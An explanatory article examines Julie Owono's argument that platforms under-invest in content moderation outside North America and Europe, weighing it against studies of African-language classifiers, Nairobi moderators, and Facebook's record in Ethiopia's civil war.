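# Julie Owono on content moderation in African languages and the Global South

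## Who is Julie Owono, and what does she say platforms get wrong?

Julie Owono is a French-Cameroonian lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. She runs Internet Sans Frontières (Internet Without Borders), a digital rights group based in Paris. Since 2020 she has also sat on the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta funds to review some of its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Much of her public work concerns content moderation, which means making rules about what users may post and enforcing them with software, human reviewers or both. She says that platforms invest too little in moderation outside North America and Europe, that their decision-makers know too little about the places they make rules for, and that the resulting mistakes hurt some users far more than others.

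Internet Sans Frontières began in 2007 as a group defending journalists, bloggers and activists. Owono told Digital Africa, in an interview from about 2020, that when she joined, she thought it a shame that the group took no interest in Africa, so she created an office for the continent, focused mainly on French-speaking countries. She led campaigns against internet shutdowns in Cameroon, Togo and Chad, according to OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. Facebook started consulting her in 2018 on its community standards (the published rules on what users may post) and on the idea of an outside board. When the company named the board's first twenty members in May 2020, TechAfrica News (2020) listed her with Maina Kiai and Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei as the African appointees. She later founded the Content Policy & Society Lab, which started at Stanford University and studies how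 companies, governments and civil society groups can work out moderation policy together.

### How platforms moderate a post

Suppose someone posts a threat against a neighbouring ethnic group. Another user may report the post, which sends it for review, or a classifier may flag it first. A classifier is a program that engineers have trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. If the estimate is high enough, the system can remove the post automatically. If it is middling, the post can go to a human reviewer, who checks it against the community standards and takes it down or leaves it up. A post with a low score and no reports will probably never reach a reviewer. The author of a removed post can appeal to the company, and often so can a user whose report did not lead to a removal. Errors in this process include under-removal, which leaves up posts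 that break the rules, and over-removal, which takes down posts that the rules allow.

Language matters at each of these points. Users have to understand the rules and the report button, reviewers have to be able to read the post, and classifiers have to be trained on examples in that language. Such examples are scarce for low-resource languages, which have little digitised or labelled text even if many people speak them.

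In March 2026 Meta announced plans to moderate with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits. It also lists concerns, including bias, invented outputs, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and whether such a system can protect human rights in a crisis. When the Board opened its inquiry on 1 October 2026, it asked the public for research on low-resource languages, so it evidently considers the benefit for those languages unproven.

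### What the Oversight Board can order

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can go to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer hard cases itself. The Board began taking cases in October 2020 and accepts very few. In a June 2022 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Julie Owono on the Importance of Establishing a Democratic Agenda* (2022), Owono recalled that the Board had received about 1.5 million appeals by the previous October and had published 23 decisions. A committee of members looks for cases that represent a recurring problem. The Board then normally has 90 days to rule, Owono explained in another podcast, Wonks and War Rooms' *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023), where she accepted that its decisions generally come after the fact. Members apply a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. They ask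 whether the rule was clear to the user, whether Meta's interference was necessary to a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate.

When the Board rules that a post should be restored or removed, Meta must comply, but only for that post. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject. Owono said that Meta had responded to 128 of 180 recommendations by March 2023. In January 2026, Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, said Meta had carried out or was carrying out about three quarters of the recommendations. He was speaking on *Five Years of the Oversight Board, from Experiment to Essential Institution*, an episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the Board sponsored.

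Owono values even Meta's duty to respond to the Board's recommendations. She told Wonks and War Rooms that her own organisation had made "countless" recommendations to companies without necessarily getting any follow-up. Outside lawyers are more sceptical of the Board. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that so few cases are unlikely to have much effect on so much content, and that the Board's survival probably depends on Meta's continued funding. Owono responded to the point about numbers in January 2026, saying that a well-chosen case lets the company fix a problem for nearly everyone who uses the platform.

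That may be so, but the fix then depends on Meta's consent. Meta can turn down the Board's recommendations on nearly everything Owono complains of (budgets, staffing, which languages the reviewers read). The Board can order Meta to restore a wrongly deleted post in Hausa, but it can't make Meta hire anyone who reads the language.

### The argument, from 2018 to 2026

Owono's main statements on unequal moderation are spread across op-eds and interviews, and some are only a sentence or two long. An early version of her argument appears in Adweknow's *Interview with Julie Owono, Executive Director of Internet Without Borders*, which is undated but from the late 2010s. She said there that a platform entering an African market also has to understand that market and adapt its "cleaning" tools to local realities. By about 2020 she was making the point more sharply, telling Digital Africa that social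 networks must do better on content in Africa "without waiting for carnage" to notice a problem.

In March 2023, Owono told Wonks and War Rooms that most Meta users live outside North America and Europe, while most reporting on the harms of social media concerns those two regions. She prefers the name "global majority" for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, which others call the Global South. She gave no figure for Meta's users there, though the company's own counts could show whether she is right. If moderation is worse outside North America and Europe, then it is worse for most of Meta's users, though where they live doesn't prove that Meta neglects them.

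In January 2021, Owono wrote an op-ed for the news outlet Nation about who makes content moderation decisions. In the passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Let's fix Facebook's content issues*, she wrote that the people making the crucial decisions come mostly from "North American and European elites" and know little about the issues that people elsewhere face. She wanted platforms to draw on "local knowledge, languages, debates and context". She mentions languages only as one item in that list, which is fairly typical of her.

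In June 2021, Owono told the news site Rest of World that her organisation had warned companies "to invest more in content moderation". She meant investing in more moderators and in more effort to explain to authorities that the platforms have rules everybody should respect. The Berkman Klein Center reproduced her remarks.

In her Just Security op-ed on Kenya, *Banning Content Platforms is Not a Solution to Hate Speech* (9 August 2022), Owono offers a reason why a company with Meta's income would underspend on moderation. The op-ed also has her clearest words on the inequality itself, describing "inequities in content moderation investments" that people around the world, including her own organisation, had denounced. She recalled arguing in October 2020 that companies behave less responsibly in markets with "apparently less regulatory risk", although the harm from bad content there "could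 be tenfold". On this account, companies moderate carefully where a regulator might punish them, and the places without such a regulator tend to be where a violent rumour does the most damage. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but "tenfold" is a figure of speech, since she offered no measurement to support it.

In the June 2022 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, Owono said that virtually everyone in the United States knows they can report a post and get an answer, while people in many other countries hardly use the report button. She attributed this more to distrust of institutions than to software, because people who live where going to the police achieves nothing see no reason to expect more from Facebook. She mentioned "data about the inequalities" in the use of the button but did not name the data, so readers can't check the claim from the interview. If she is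 right, a platform that relies on reports to find bad posts will find fewer of them in those countries, and its staff in California may mistake a low number of reports for a low number of problems.

Later in the same interview, she described users' fear of being judged by a moderator who, for all they know, neither "speaks our language" nor understands their situation, or by a machine learning model that blocks what they say. She was answering a question about business models and talking about users in general, and her complaint was that they cannot find out who or what judged them. People who quote this remark can easily overstate it, because she did not assert that Meta's moderators lack the languages, although she plainly suspects it. She was also talking about over-removal, whereas an unused report button leads to under-removal. Her case covers both, and fixing one can make the other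 worse. If a platform simply deletes more in a language its staff read badly, it will remove more threats but also more innocent posts.

Owono's most recent comments are in the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, an interview on the Board's website by April 2026. She said the consequences of getting moderation wrong "are not evenly distributed" and fall on speakers of lower-resource languages, users in conflict zones, and journalists and activists facing coordinated harassment. She said errors in some countries "can lead to broken lives", such as when hate speech escalates into offline violence or activists lose their accounts with no recourse.

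### Too little money, too little knowledge, unequal harm

Owono tends to combine three claims, about spending, local knowledge and unequal harm, but some could be true while others are false. A company could spend heavily on moderating Swahili and still hire people who miss the politics behind a slur. Even if it got both the spending and the knowledge right, the harm could still be unequal. Suppose a platform misses one in twenty threats both in Norway and in a country where the police ignore threats. The error rates are the same, but the people threatened in the second country are in more danger.

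Owono gives the least support for her claim that platforms spend too little. In the op-ed and the long interviews, she gives no budget by region, no count of moderators by language and no comparison of what Meta spends on a user in Kenya and a user in Canada. The only outside finding she cites on Kenya comes from Global Witness, a campaign group, which reported that Facebook had accepted hate-filled advertisements there before the 2022 election. That is evidence of a failure, and underspending is one possible cause. Her organisation has also researched companies in Africa, but its January 2018 report, as the World Economic Forum's *How social media giants are failing African users* (2018) describes it, criticised two telecom operators, Orange Senegal and Safaricom, over privacy and free expression, which has no bearing on what Facebook spends on moderators. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*,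 an academic article with a focus on Africa, finds, as she does, that companies put too few human moderators and too little AI into such markets.

Confidentiality may explain why Owono gives no figures. Carozza told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that board members receive a great deal of confidential information from Meta, under agreements about what they may reveal. Owono may know more than she can publish, but readers can't give her credit for figures she hasn't provided.

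She has also grown more cautious about what money can do. She told the Technology Policy Institute that, as an activist, she thought a company worth billions could easily take bad posts down. Joining the Board left her "extremely humbled". This change fits her complaint about knowledge much better than it fits a complaint about budgets alone.

Owono speaks from experience on the second complaint, that decision-makers know too little about the places concerned. Facebook consulted her for two years before she joined the Board, and she has since spent six years on the Board, which sees the company's reasoning in individual cases. In January 2026 she said that the Board's choice of cases, including one from the war in Ethiopia, had exposed "blind spots" at Meta, and that the company had sometimes been grateful. She is well placed to say this, but she was describing the usefulness of her own Board,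 on an episode that the Board paid for. A handful of cases chosen because they were difficult can also show only that blind spots exist, not how common they are or whether Meta has fewer of them in Europe.

Owono's most convincing argument is that moderation errors do more harm in some places than in others, though she has no measurement of the difference. Hate speech that stays up is more dangerous in a country without, as she told the Technology Policy Institute, "the robust institutions to respond to those threats". A wrongful removal also does more harm where people have nowhere else to speak. She told Digital Africa that without online media "we wouldn't know what is happening" in Cameroon's English-speaking area, parts of which were closed to the press. This argument holds even if Meta's software and staff make no more mistakes in Africa than elsewhere. In the Oversight Board interview,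 however, she went further and said that failures of moderation tend to fall on communities that are already marginalised. This could mean that errors hurt those communities more, or that the systems err more often for their users. The second claim would need error rates by language to support it, and she cited none.

Owono has published very little specifically about African languages. Neither the Kenya op-ed nor the long interviews of 2022, 2023 and January 2026 discuss how moderation performs in any particular African language. On the Center for Humane Technology's September 2020 podcast *Facebook Goes ‘2Africa’*, she discussed an undersea internet cable and the risk of "digital colonialism". Most of her work on the continent has been about governments that censor or cut off the internet. Her closest work to the technical problem is a project from her Stanford fellowship, between 2019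 and 2021. ThinkND's speaker profile, *Julie Owono*, describes it as a policy and technical solution for bringing local knowledge and context into algorithmic moderation.

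## Does the evidence show that moderation fails in African languages?

Owono gives no figures for what platforms spend on moderation. Critics who want one usually quote the share of Facebook's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation that went to the United States, which was 87%. The other 13% went to the rest of the world, although only about a tenth of Facebook's daily users lived in North America. The New York Times reported the figures in October 2021, from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company that year. A company spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out Facebook's outside fact-checkers, most of whom work outside the United States.

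People often apply this figure too broadly. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) applies it to Meta's whole "global misinformation budget", but the document covered only the time spent classifying misinformation. It left out hate speech and threats and gave no separate share for Africa. The figure therefore supports Owono's suspicion about priorities only for one kind of work five years ago, and it doesn't show what Meta spends on moderating Swahili.

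A study of Twitter addresses her complaint more directly. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a full day of tweets from September 2022 to simulate how much the company's moderators could have reduced users' exposure to hate. They based the simulation on the staff numbers that X, as Twitter is now called, reported in 2023. They estimated that moderators could noticeably reduce exposure in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because of the volume of tweets and partly because software detects hate less well in Arabic. This fits Owono's broader claim about the Global South, where most speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese live. But X reported the staff numbers under European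 Union law, so they may not describe its staff elsewhere well.

### Which languages platforms cover

In April 2019 Reuters reported that Facebook offered its menus and prompts in 111 languages and had translated its community standards into 41 of them. Its reviewers spoke about 50 languages, and its automated tools for finding hate speech worked in about 30. By October 2021 Facebook said its reviewers covered more than 70 languages. That is progress, but the total doesn't show how many reviewers each language has. A former platform employee told Shahid and colleagues that one company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

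TikTok publishes even less. In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) reports that the company would not tell the Christian Science Monitor in 2026 which African languages its AI moderation tools cover. Chamisa runs a start-up that builds moderation software for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the gap. He also cites a 2025 survey of large language models, which found that only 42 African languages had any meaningful presence in them, and that the models handled only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy with any consistency. These limits matter because Meta plans to moderate with such models.

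Platforms can produce moderation figures by language when a law requires it. The European Union makes large platforms report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of its 24 official languages. Many platforms do this badly, but Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). The rule covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Swahili, which has at least 80 million.

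### Why classifiers do worse in these languages

For most African languages, nobody has labelled the thousands of posts that a classifier needs, and the same shortage can hold back large language models, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Even collecting the posts is hard. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) wanted tweets in 15 African languages, but Twitter's data service could recognise only two of the sub-Saharan languages they needed, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the others, they had to search by keyword, location and account, then build their own software to identify each tweet's language. The usual online marketplaces for data labellers had no suitable workers, so the researchers recruited and trained native speakers.

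More data would not solve everything, because the same word can be harmless in one place and offensive in another. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria and can be an insult in the south. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more often means "gay" in Kenya. A classifier trained on Kenyan posts may therefore flag a Tanzanian's greeting to her friend.

Slurs also change. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they were using the title of a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"). A classifier trained only on the older posts would not have learned to flag that phrase.

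Many East Africans mix Swahili and English within a sentence when they write online, and young people in Nairobi use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili with many borrowed words. Spelling also varies. Neither language's resources fully cover mixed text like this, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains, and most safety tests leave it out.

Swahili grammar causes another problem. Before a language model can process a word, software splits it into pieces, usually by looking for strings of letters that often occur together in its training text. If most of that text is English, the software can split words wrongly in a language that puts a whole clause into one word. Protesters used the hashtag #TupataneTuesday, where *tupatane* means "let's meet each other", from *tu-* ("we"), *-pat-* ("meet") and *-ane* ("each other"). Wrong splits can lose that meaning before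 the classifier judges the post.

### How well the software scores

Muhammad and colleagues had native speakers label the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and then tested several models on them. The table gives two models' scores for the hateful tweets. One is a smaller model, already trained on African-language text, that the team trained further on all 15 datasets. The other is OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 20 labelled examples in its instructions. The score, known as F1, combines precision (the share of the tweets a model labels hateful that really are) with recall (the share of the hateful tweets that it labels hateful). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), multiplied here by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

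| Language | Model trained on the 15 datasets | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 56 | 71 |
| Amharic | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 73 | 41 |
| Igbo | 91 | 75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 79 | 82 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 69 | 61 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 49 | 57 |
| Oromo | 80 | 73 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 |
| Swahili | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 85 | 64 |
| Twi | 60 | 54 |
| Xhosa | 72 | 38 |
| Yoruba | 12 | 53 |
| Zulu | 80 | 68 |

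Scores vary so widely between languages that "African languages" is hardly a useful category here. A platform could build a decent classifier for Swahili or Igbo, while its Somali classifier would be close to useless. The number of training examples doesn't explain all of the difference. Yoruba and Zulu each had fewer than 200 hateful tweets for training, yet the trained model scored 12 in one and 80 in the other.

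Hate speech is harder to detect in real feeds than in these tests. Muhammad and colleagues gathered most of their tweets by searching for likely insults, so hate was far more common in their data than on a platform. *NaijaHate* (2024), which used a representative sample of Nigerian tweets, found that the usual test sets overstate real performance at least twofold. Moderators would have to check about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to deal with 60% of hateful Nigerian tweets.

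GPT-4o is also several generations old, and current models probably do better than the table suggests. Tonneau and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.1 on their representative tweets in eight languages, and it found much of the hate only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. None of the eight languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, so the result shows only that a newer model still has trouble telling hate from harmless tweets.

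The software may be no worse for Africans who tweet in English than it is for Americans. Tonneau and colleagues also sampled tweets from Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, which were chosen in *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the same data, because English is the main language on Twitter there. They measured how well the best available classifier ranked hateful tweets above the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.10 for Kenya, 0.05 for Nigeria and 0.07 for the United States, which is poor in all three countries. Kenyans seem to be worse served when they write in Swahili. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that Perspective, Google's widely used tool for scoring abusive text, underrated toxic posts in Swahili but judged similar posts in English and German more accurately.

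### Missing threats and deleting harmless posts

A weak classifier makes both kinds of error at once. Suppose, for example, that speakers of one language post 100,000 harmless messages and 500 threats in a day, and the platform removes every post the classifier scores above a threshold.

| Classifier (illustrative) | Threats removed | Threats left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 100 | 500 |
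| Weak, high threshold | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Weak, middle threshold | 250 | 250 | 2,000 |
| Weak, low threshold | 400 | 100 | 8,000 |

At the middle threshold, the platform leaves half of the threats up, and eight of every nine posts it removes are harmless. To reduce both errors, it needs a better classifier, or people who can read the language and check what the software flags.

A Kenyan case is an example of over-removal. Meta had wrongly classed the word "tugeges" as a slur, and an automated review removed a comment on Kenyan politics that contained it. The user appealed, and in December 2025 the Oversight Board overturned the removal. Four months later, the Board's staff interviewed two members of a Kenyan free-expression coalition that had submitted comments on the case, in *The Most Important Thing* (2026). One of them, Rachel Olpengs, praised the Board for looking at what the user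 meant by the word at the time, and said that words often change meaning around elections.

The case supports Owono's complaint about knowledge more than her complaint about money. Meta already had a rule and software to enforce it in Kenya, but was wrong about the word. Someone who follows Kenyan politics might have caught the mistake before a user had to take it to an outside board.

### What happens to posts and users

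Tonneau and colleagues checked five months later which of the hateful tweets had disappeared. They found that 8 of 52 were gone in the American sample, 6 of 59 in the Kenyan sample and 4 of 51 in the Nigerian sample. These differences are weak evidence that Twitter neglects Africa, because three more removals in Kenya would have matched the American rate, and some users may have deleted their own tweets. The tweets were also mostly in English, so they are of little use for judging moderation in African languages. The plainer finding is that Twitter left up about 80% of hateful tweets across the eight languages in the main sample, and the researchers found no clear link between removal and language. Users in Kenya may be getting much the same moderation as users in the United States.

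The most detailed evidence on Swahili comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) surveyed 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. She also interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates, and held a discussion with ten language researchers. More than 78% of the users were worried about misleading and inciting posts. About 70% had reported a post, and 46% of those users said the platform had acted.

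The reporting figure seems to conflict with Owono's remark that people in many countries hardly use the report button, although frequent users who answer a survey about moderation are probably more likely than most to report posts. One of the interviews does fit her point about distrust. A Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that was impersonating her relative, and nothing happened for a month. Then she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in under two hours. She blamed the delay on the account being in Swahili. She may be right, but Facebook has also been slow to respond to many English speakers.

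*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares answers from users of Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Tamil and Quechua, 562 people in all. Only 22% of the Swahili speakers said that a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 41% of the Maghrebi Arabic speakers, 42% of the Quechua speakers and 58% of the Tamil speakers. The Swahili speakers were also more satisfied with the outcome of their reports.

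This could mean that platforms moderate Swahili fairly well, or that they barely moderate it. Three quarters of the Swahili group were worried about hate speech, which suggests too little moderation. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate it. But the survey relied on people's own accounts and had no English-speaking group for comparison, so it can't show whether Swahili speakers get worse moderation than Americans.

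### The reviewers in Nairobi

Platforms leave much of the human review of African posts to outside contractors. Sama, which began in California, moderated for Meta from Nairobi between 2019 and January 2023. Majorel, another contractor there, briefly took over Meta's work and has also moderated for TikTok. Moderators told Elswah that Meta had since moved the work to Ghana, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

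These contractors hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili from the whole region. One former moderator said her team had to guess at Tanzanian usage. She asked the person who checked her work, but he was Kenyan too, and wrong guesses still lowered her score. Meta's Swahili moderators also spent part of their day on English posts from countries such as Norway and the United States. Kenya therefore has many moderators, but they spend much of their time on posts from other countries.

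TikTok's Nairobi operation had a similar problem, according to a Christian Science Monitor account cited by Chamisa. Bereket Tsegay, a moderator who spoke Amharic, also had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many users had reported it. He would miss a threat that sounded calm, and a group of users could silence an opponent by reporting the opponent's videos often enough.

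Working conditions make careful judgement even harder. Moderators across the four languages studied told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, an eight-hour shift with an hour's break allows about 25 seconds for each. In Nairobi, that hour had to cover lunch, toilet breaks and any time to recover from a distressing video.

Many of the Kenyan moderators didn't know what the job was when they applied, and some thought they would be creating content. Their employers forbade them to discuss it even with their families. When Sama gave up the Meta contract, more than 180 of them lost their jobs, and moderators sued Sama and Meta. Others have joined a union with over 150 members. Elswah argues that exhausted reviewers make more mistakes, which seems very likely, but she had no error rates to test this.

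### Missing data or company choices?

Companies tell researchers that moderation tools for low-resource languages are hard and expensive to build because so little data exists. Shahid and colleagues think this explanation understates the companies' own responsibility. They interviewed 22 people who work on language software or on detecting harmful posts in Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Tamil and Quechua, including four from the safety teams of Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. Many said platforms hold the posts researchers need and have been closing off access to them. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and TikTok opens its data service only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Small firms said the big companies liked their datasets but wanted them for free.

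A former Meta employee in the study said that the safety team had put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. This firsthand account is close to Owono's explanation. The other interviewees are mostly researchers and founders who would gain if platforms paid for local work. Elswah co-wrote this study and led both of the Center for Democracy & Technology studies, so the three studies are less independent of one another than they look.

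Still, the *AfriHate* results lend the argument some support. With grant money and native speakers, an academic team trained a model that beat GPT-4o at detecting hate speech in 10 of 15 African languages. Meta could pay for the same work many times over and has far more posts to train on. Meta can fairly say that Somali or Yoruba is still difficult, but a shortage of data is no longer much of an excuse for Swahili, where the team's model scored 88.

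## What does Ethiopia show about moderation in a conflict?

Owono criticised moderation in Ethiopia before the country's civil war began. In February 2020 Ethiopia adopted a law against hate speech and disinformation, and she blamed the platforms for it. "Facebook, Google, and Twitter have barely heard our calls so far," she said in Internet Without Borders' *Ethiopia’s new hate speech law*, a statement from about the same time. She expected other African governments, "helpless" against the problem, to pass "unjust laws" too. The BBC World Service interviewed her later that month, and the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quoted her warning that "insufficient and inadequate content moderation" had begun to threaten free speech in some places, including Ethiopia.

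Owono argued that a company's failure to remove harmful posts can lead to state censorship. If Facebook leaves up calls for ethnic violence, the government has a reason, or an excuse, to punish speech. The Ethiopian law allows up to three years in prison and a $3,000 fine, according to BBC World Service's *Ethiopia's new law banning online hate speech*. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had warned in October 2019 that the draft defined hate speech extremely broadly, punished people even for possessing it, and required platforms to monitor and take down posts (*Hate speech and disinformation law*).

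Owono probably put too little blame on the government. The government had already shut down the internet in 2019, and Access Now's *Ethiopia’s hate speech and disinformation law* describes how the previous government blocked and punished its online critics. Ethiopia's leaders might have wanted such a law even if Facebook had moderated well.

Owono's other known remarks on Ethiopia are brief. Her organisation planned to extend its tracking of hate speech to Ethiopia and to build a database that would help automated moderation take account of language and context. In June 2022 she told the Technology Policy Institute that the Oversight Board looks for cases that pose hard questions for Meta, and one of her examples was an Ethiopian case about alleged human rights violations during an ethnic conflict. She also mentioned an Ethiopian case when she spoke about Meta's "blind spots" in January 2026.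 In Africanews' *Who controls Africa's digital voice* (2026), she criticised laws against online speech in Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and elsewhere, but did not mention Ethiopia. She does not discuss in any of these remarks how well platforms moderated Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya during the war, so the evidence for that has to come from other people.

### The war and the leaked documents

The war began on 4 November 2020, after a power struggle between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the ruling party of the northern region of Tigray. The TPLF fought federal troops and forces from neighbouring Amhara. All sides committed atrocities against civilians. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. A peace deal stopped most of the fighting in November 2022, but Gathimba's *Meta Returns to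 Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) reports that the truce has since collapsed. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) records that the government cut off Tigray's internet for months. People there could not report or answer posts about them.

Facebook had plenty of warning about its moderation in Ethiopia. Haacaaluu Hundeessa, a popular Oromo musician, was shot dead on 29 June 2020, and more than 160 people died in the unrest that followed. AFEX, an African network of free-expression groups, published an open letter in which 36 organisations asked Facebook to hire enough reviewers for every language spoken in Ethiopia. At the time, users could report posts in Amharic and English, but not fully in Oromo or Tigrinya. Owono's organisation isn't among the listed signatories.

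Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, used to be a partner of Meta. Much of its commentary *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023) draws on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, which contain Facebook's own view of its readiness. Facebook's software found 97% of the hate speech it removed worldwide, but could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo, the two most widely used languages in Ethiopia. The company began to improve detection in these languages only at the end of 2020, around the time the war broke out.

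In one leaked document from 2021, Facebook staff put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated the company's capacity to deal with incitement there at zero out of three, according to Amnesty International. In another, an employee admitted that the company lacked "human review capacity" before that year's elections. These documents are some of the best evidence for Owono's complaint about investment because they come from Facebook's own staff. They support her complaint about ignorance less well, since the people who wrote them knew how dangerous the situation was.

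Crisis Group repeats a press estimate, also based on the leaks, that Facebook had one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians. In a country of over 100 million people, that would mean more than 1,500 moderators, which is hard to believe. If the ratio instead refers to Facebook users, of whom Ethiopia had perhaps six or seven million in 2020, the company had about 100 moderators for the country.

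The leaks also concern how Facebook ranked posts. Since 2017 it had favoured posts likely to draw comments and other reactions, which it measured as "meaningful social interactions". Staff proposed "soft actions" for crises, which limit the harm from posts without deleting them. Amnesty International quotes a document in which an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to "go broad" with these if they greatly reduced such interactions. Facebook did plan temporary experiments in Ethiopia. More Amharic reviewers would not have solved this problem, because it came from the company's goals for its feed.

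### Fourteen advertisements

In 2022, Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* tested whether Facebook's moderation had improved. The campaign group took 12 of the worst Amharic posts collected by the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, four each aimed at Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Some called directly for killing. Monitoring groups had already reported all 12 to Facebook, but five were still up. Global Witness submitted the texts as advertisements scheduled for a future date, so that it could delete them before anyone saw them. Facebook approved all 12.

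A Meta spokesperson accepted that Facebook should have rejected the ads. The spokesperson said the company had added staff with local expertise and built up its capacity to catch hateful posts in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, including Amharic. But the spokesperson also said that "both machines and people make mistakes" and that Facebook can review an ad again once it is live. A week after telling Facebook about the problem, Global Witness submitted two more hateful ads, and Facebook approved both within hours.

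Fourteen ads are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If Facebook normally caught even a quarter of such ads, and judged each one separately, it would approve 14 in a row less than 2% of the time. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that Facebook must do even worse with those, because it claims to hold ads to a stricter standard. However, the ads were pictures of text, so the software had to read Amharic script in an image before it could assess the words. Seven of the original posts had also disappeared from Facebook, perhaps because of the reports. Global Witness submitted no English ads for comparison, so the test can't show that Facebook treated Amharic speakers worse than Americans.

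### Amnesty's report

Amnesty International went further in October 2023 and concluded that Meta had contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans through its ranking of posts and its "wholly inadequate" spending on moderation. A member of an Ethiopian group in Meta's trusted partner programme, which lets selected organisations flag dangerous posts directly, said Meta was extremely slow to react. Experts appointed by the United Nations also found signs of slow responses, too few staff, poor language coverage and too little money. Meta disagreed with Amnesty's findings but would not discuss them because of a lawsuit in Kenya. One of the people suing, Fisseha Tekle, has worked for Amnesty, so Amnesty isn't a neutral party.

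Its most quotable figure is that Meta could moderate only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages. Those four, Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, are the country's most spoken, so the gap is smaller than the figure suggests. Moderation can still be poor in a covered language, as the Amharic ads showed. Meta told Crisis Group that it had local experts working on the four languages, but it has published no staff numbers that would let outsiders check how much it spends on them.

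Amnesty cites a post by the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" on Facebook in July 2021. Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still up in October 2023. The example has little to do with language, because any Amharic reader could have told Meta what the words meant. Meta has said that it doesn't want to judge whether politicians' speech is appropriate, though it accepts that a risk of violence can outweigh the public's interest in hearing it. Abiy had blamed social media for sowing hatred when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in December 2019. His own later post makes Owono's picture of helpless governments look too favorable to them.

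### The Raya Kobo post

The Oversight Board's December 2021 decision, *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, examined how Meta handled one Amharic post. In late July that year, an Ethiopian man wrote that the TPLF had killed and raped civilians in Raya Kobo, a town in Amhara, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. He said residents had told him this. Nearly 5,000 people viewed the post in about a day, and some comments called for revenge.

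Meta's Amharic classifier flagged the post but scored it too low for automatic removal. A reviewer saw it because Meta was sampling Amharic posts with both high and low scores to improve the classifier. That reviewer, an Amharic speaker, removed the post as hate speech. When the user appealed, a second Amharic speaker agreed.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board chose the case, Meta decided that both reviewers had been wrong because the post didn't target Tigrayans as an ethnic group. It restored the post on 27 August. The Board disagreed and ordered Meta to take it down again. The Board applied a different rule from the reviewers, which bans unverifiable rumours that add to a risk of imminent violence. Nobody could check the story, since communications in Amhara were cut off and journalists couldn't get in.

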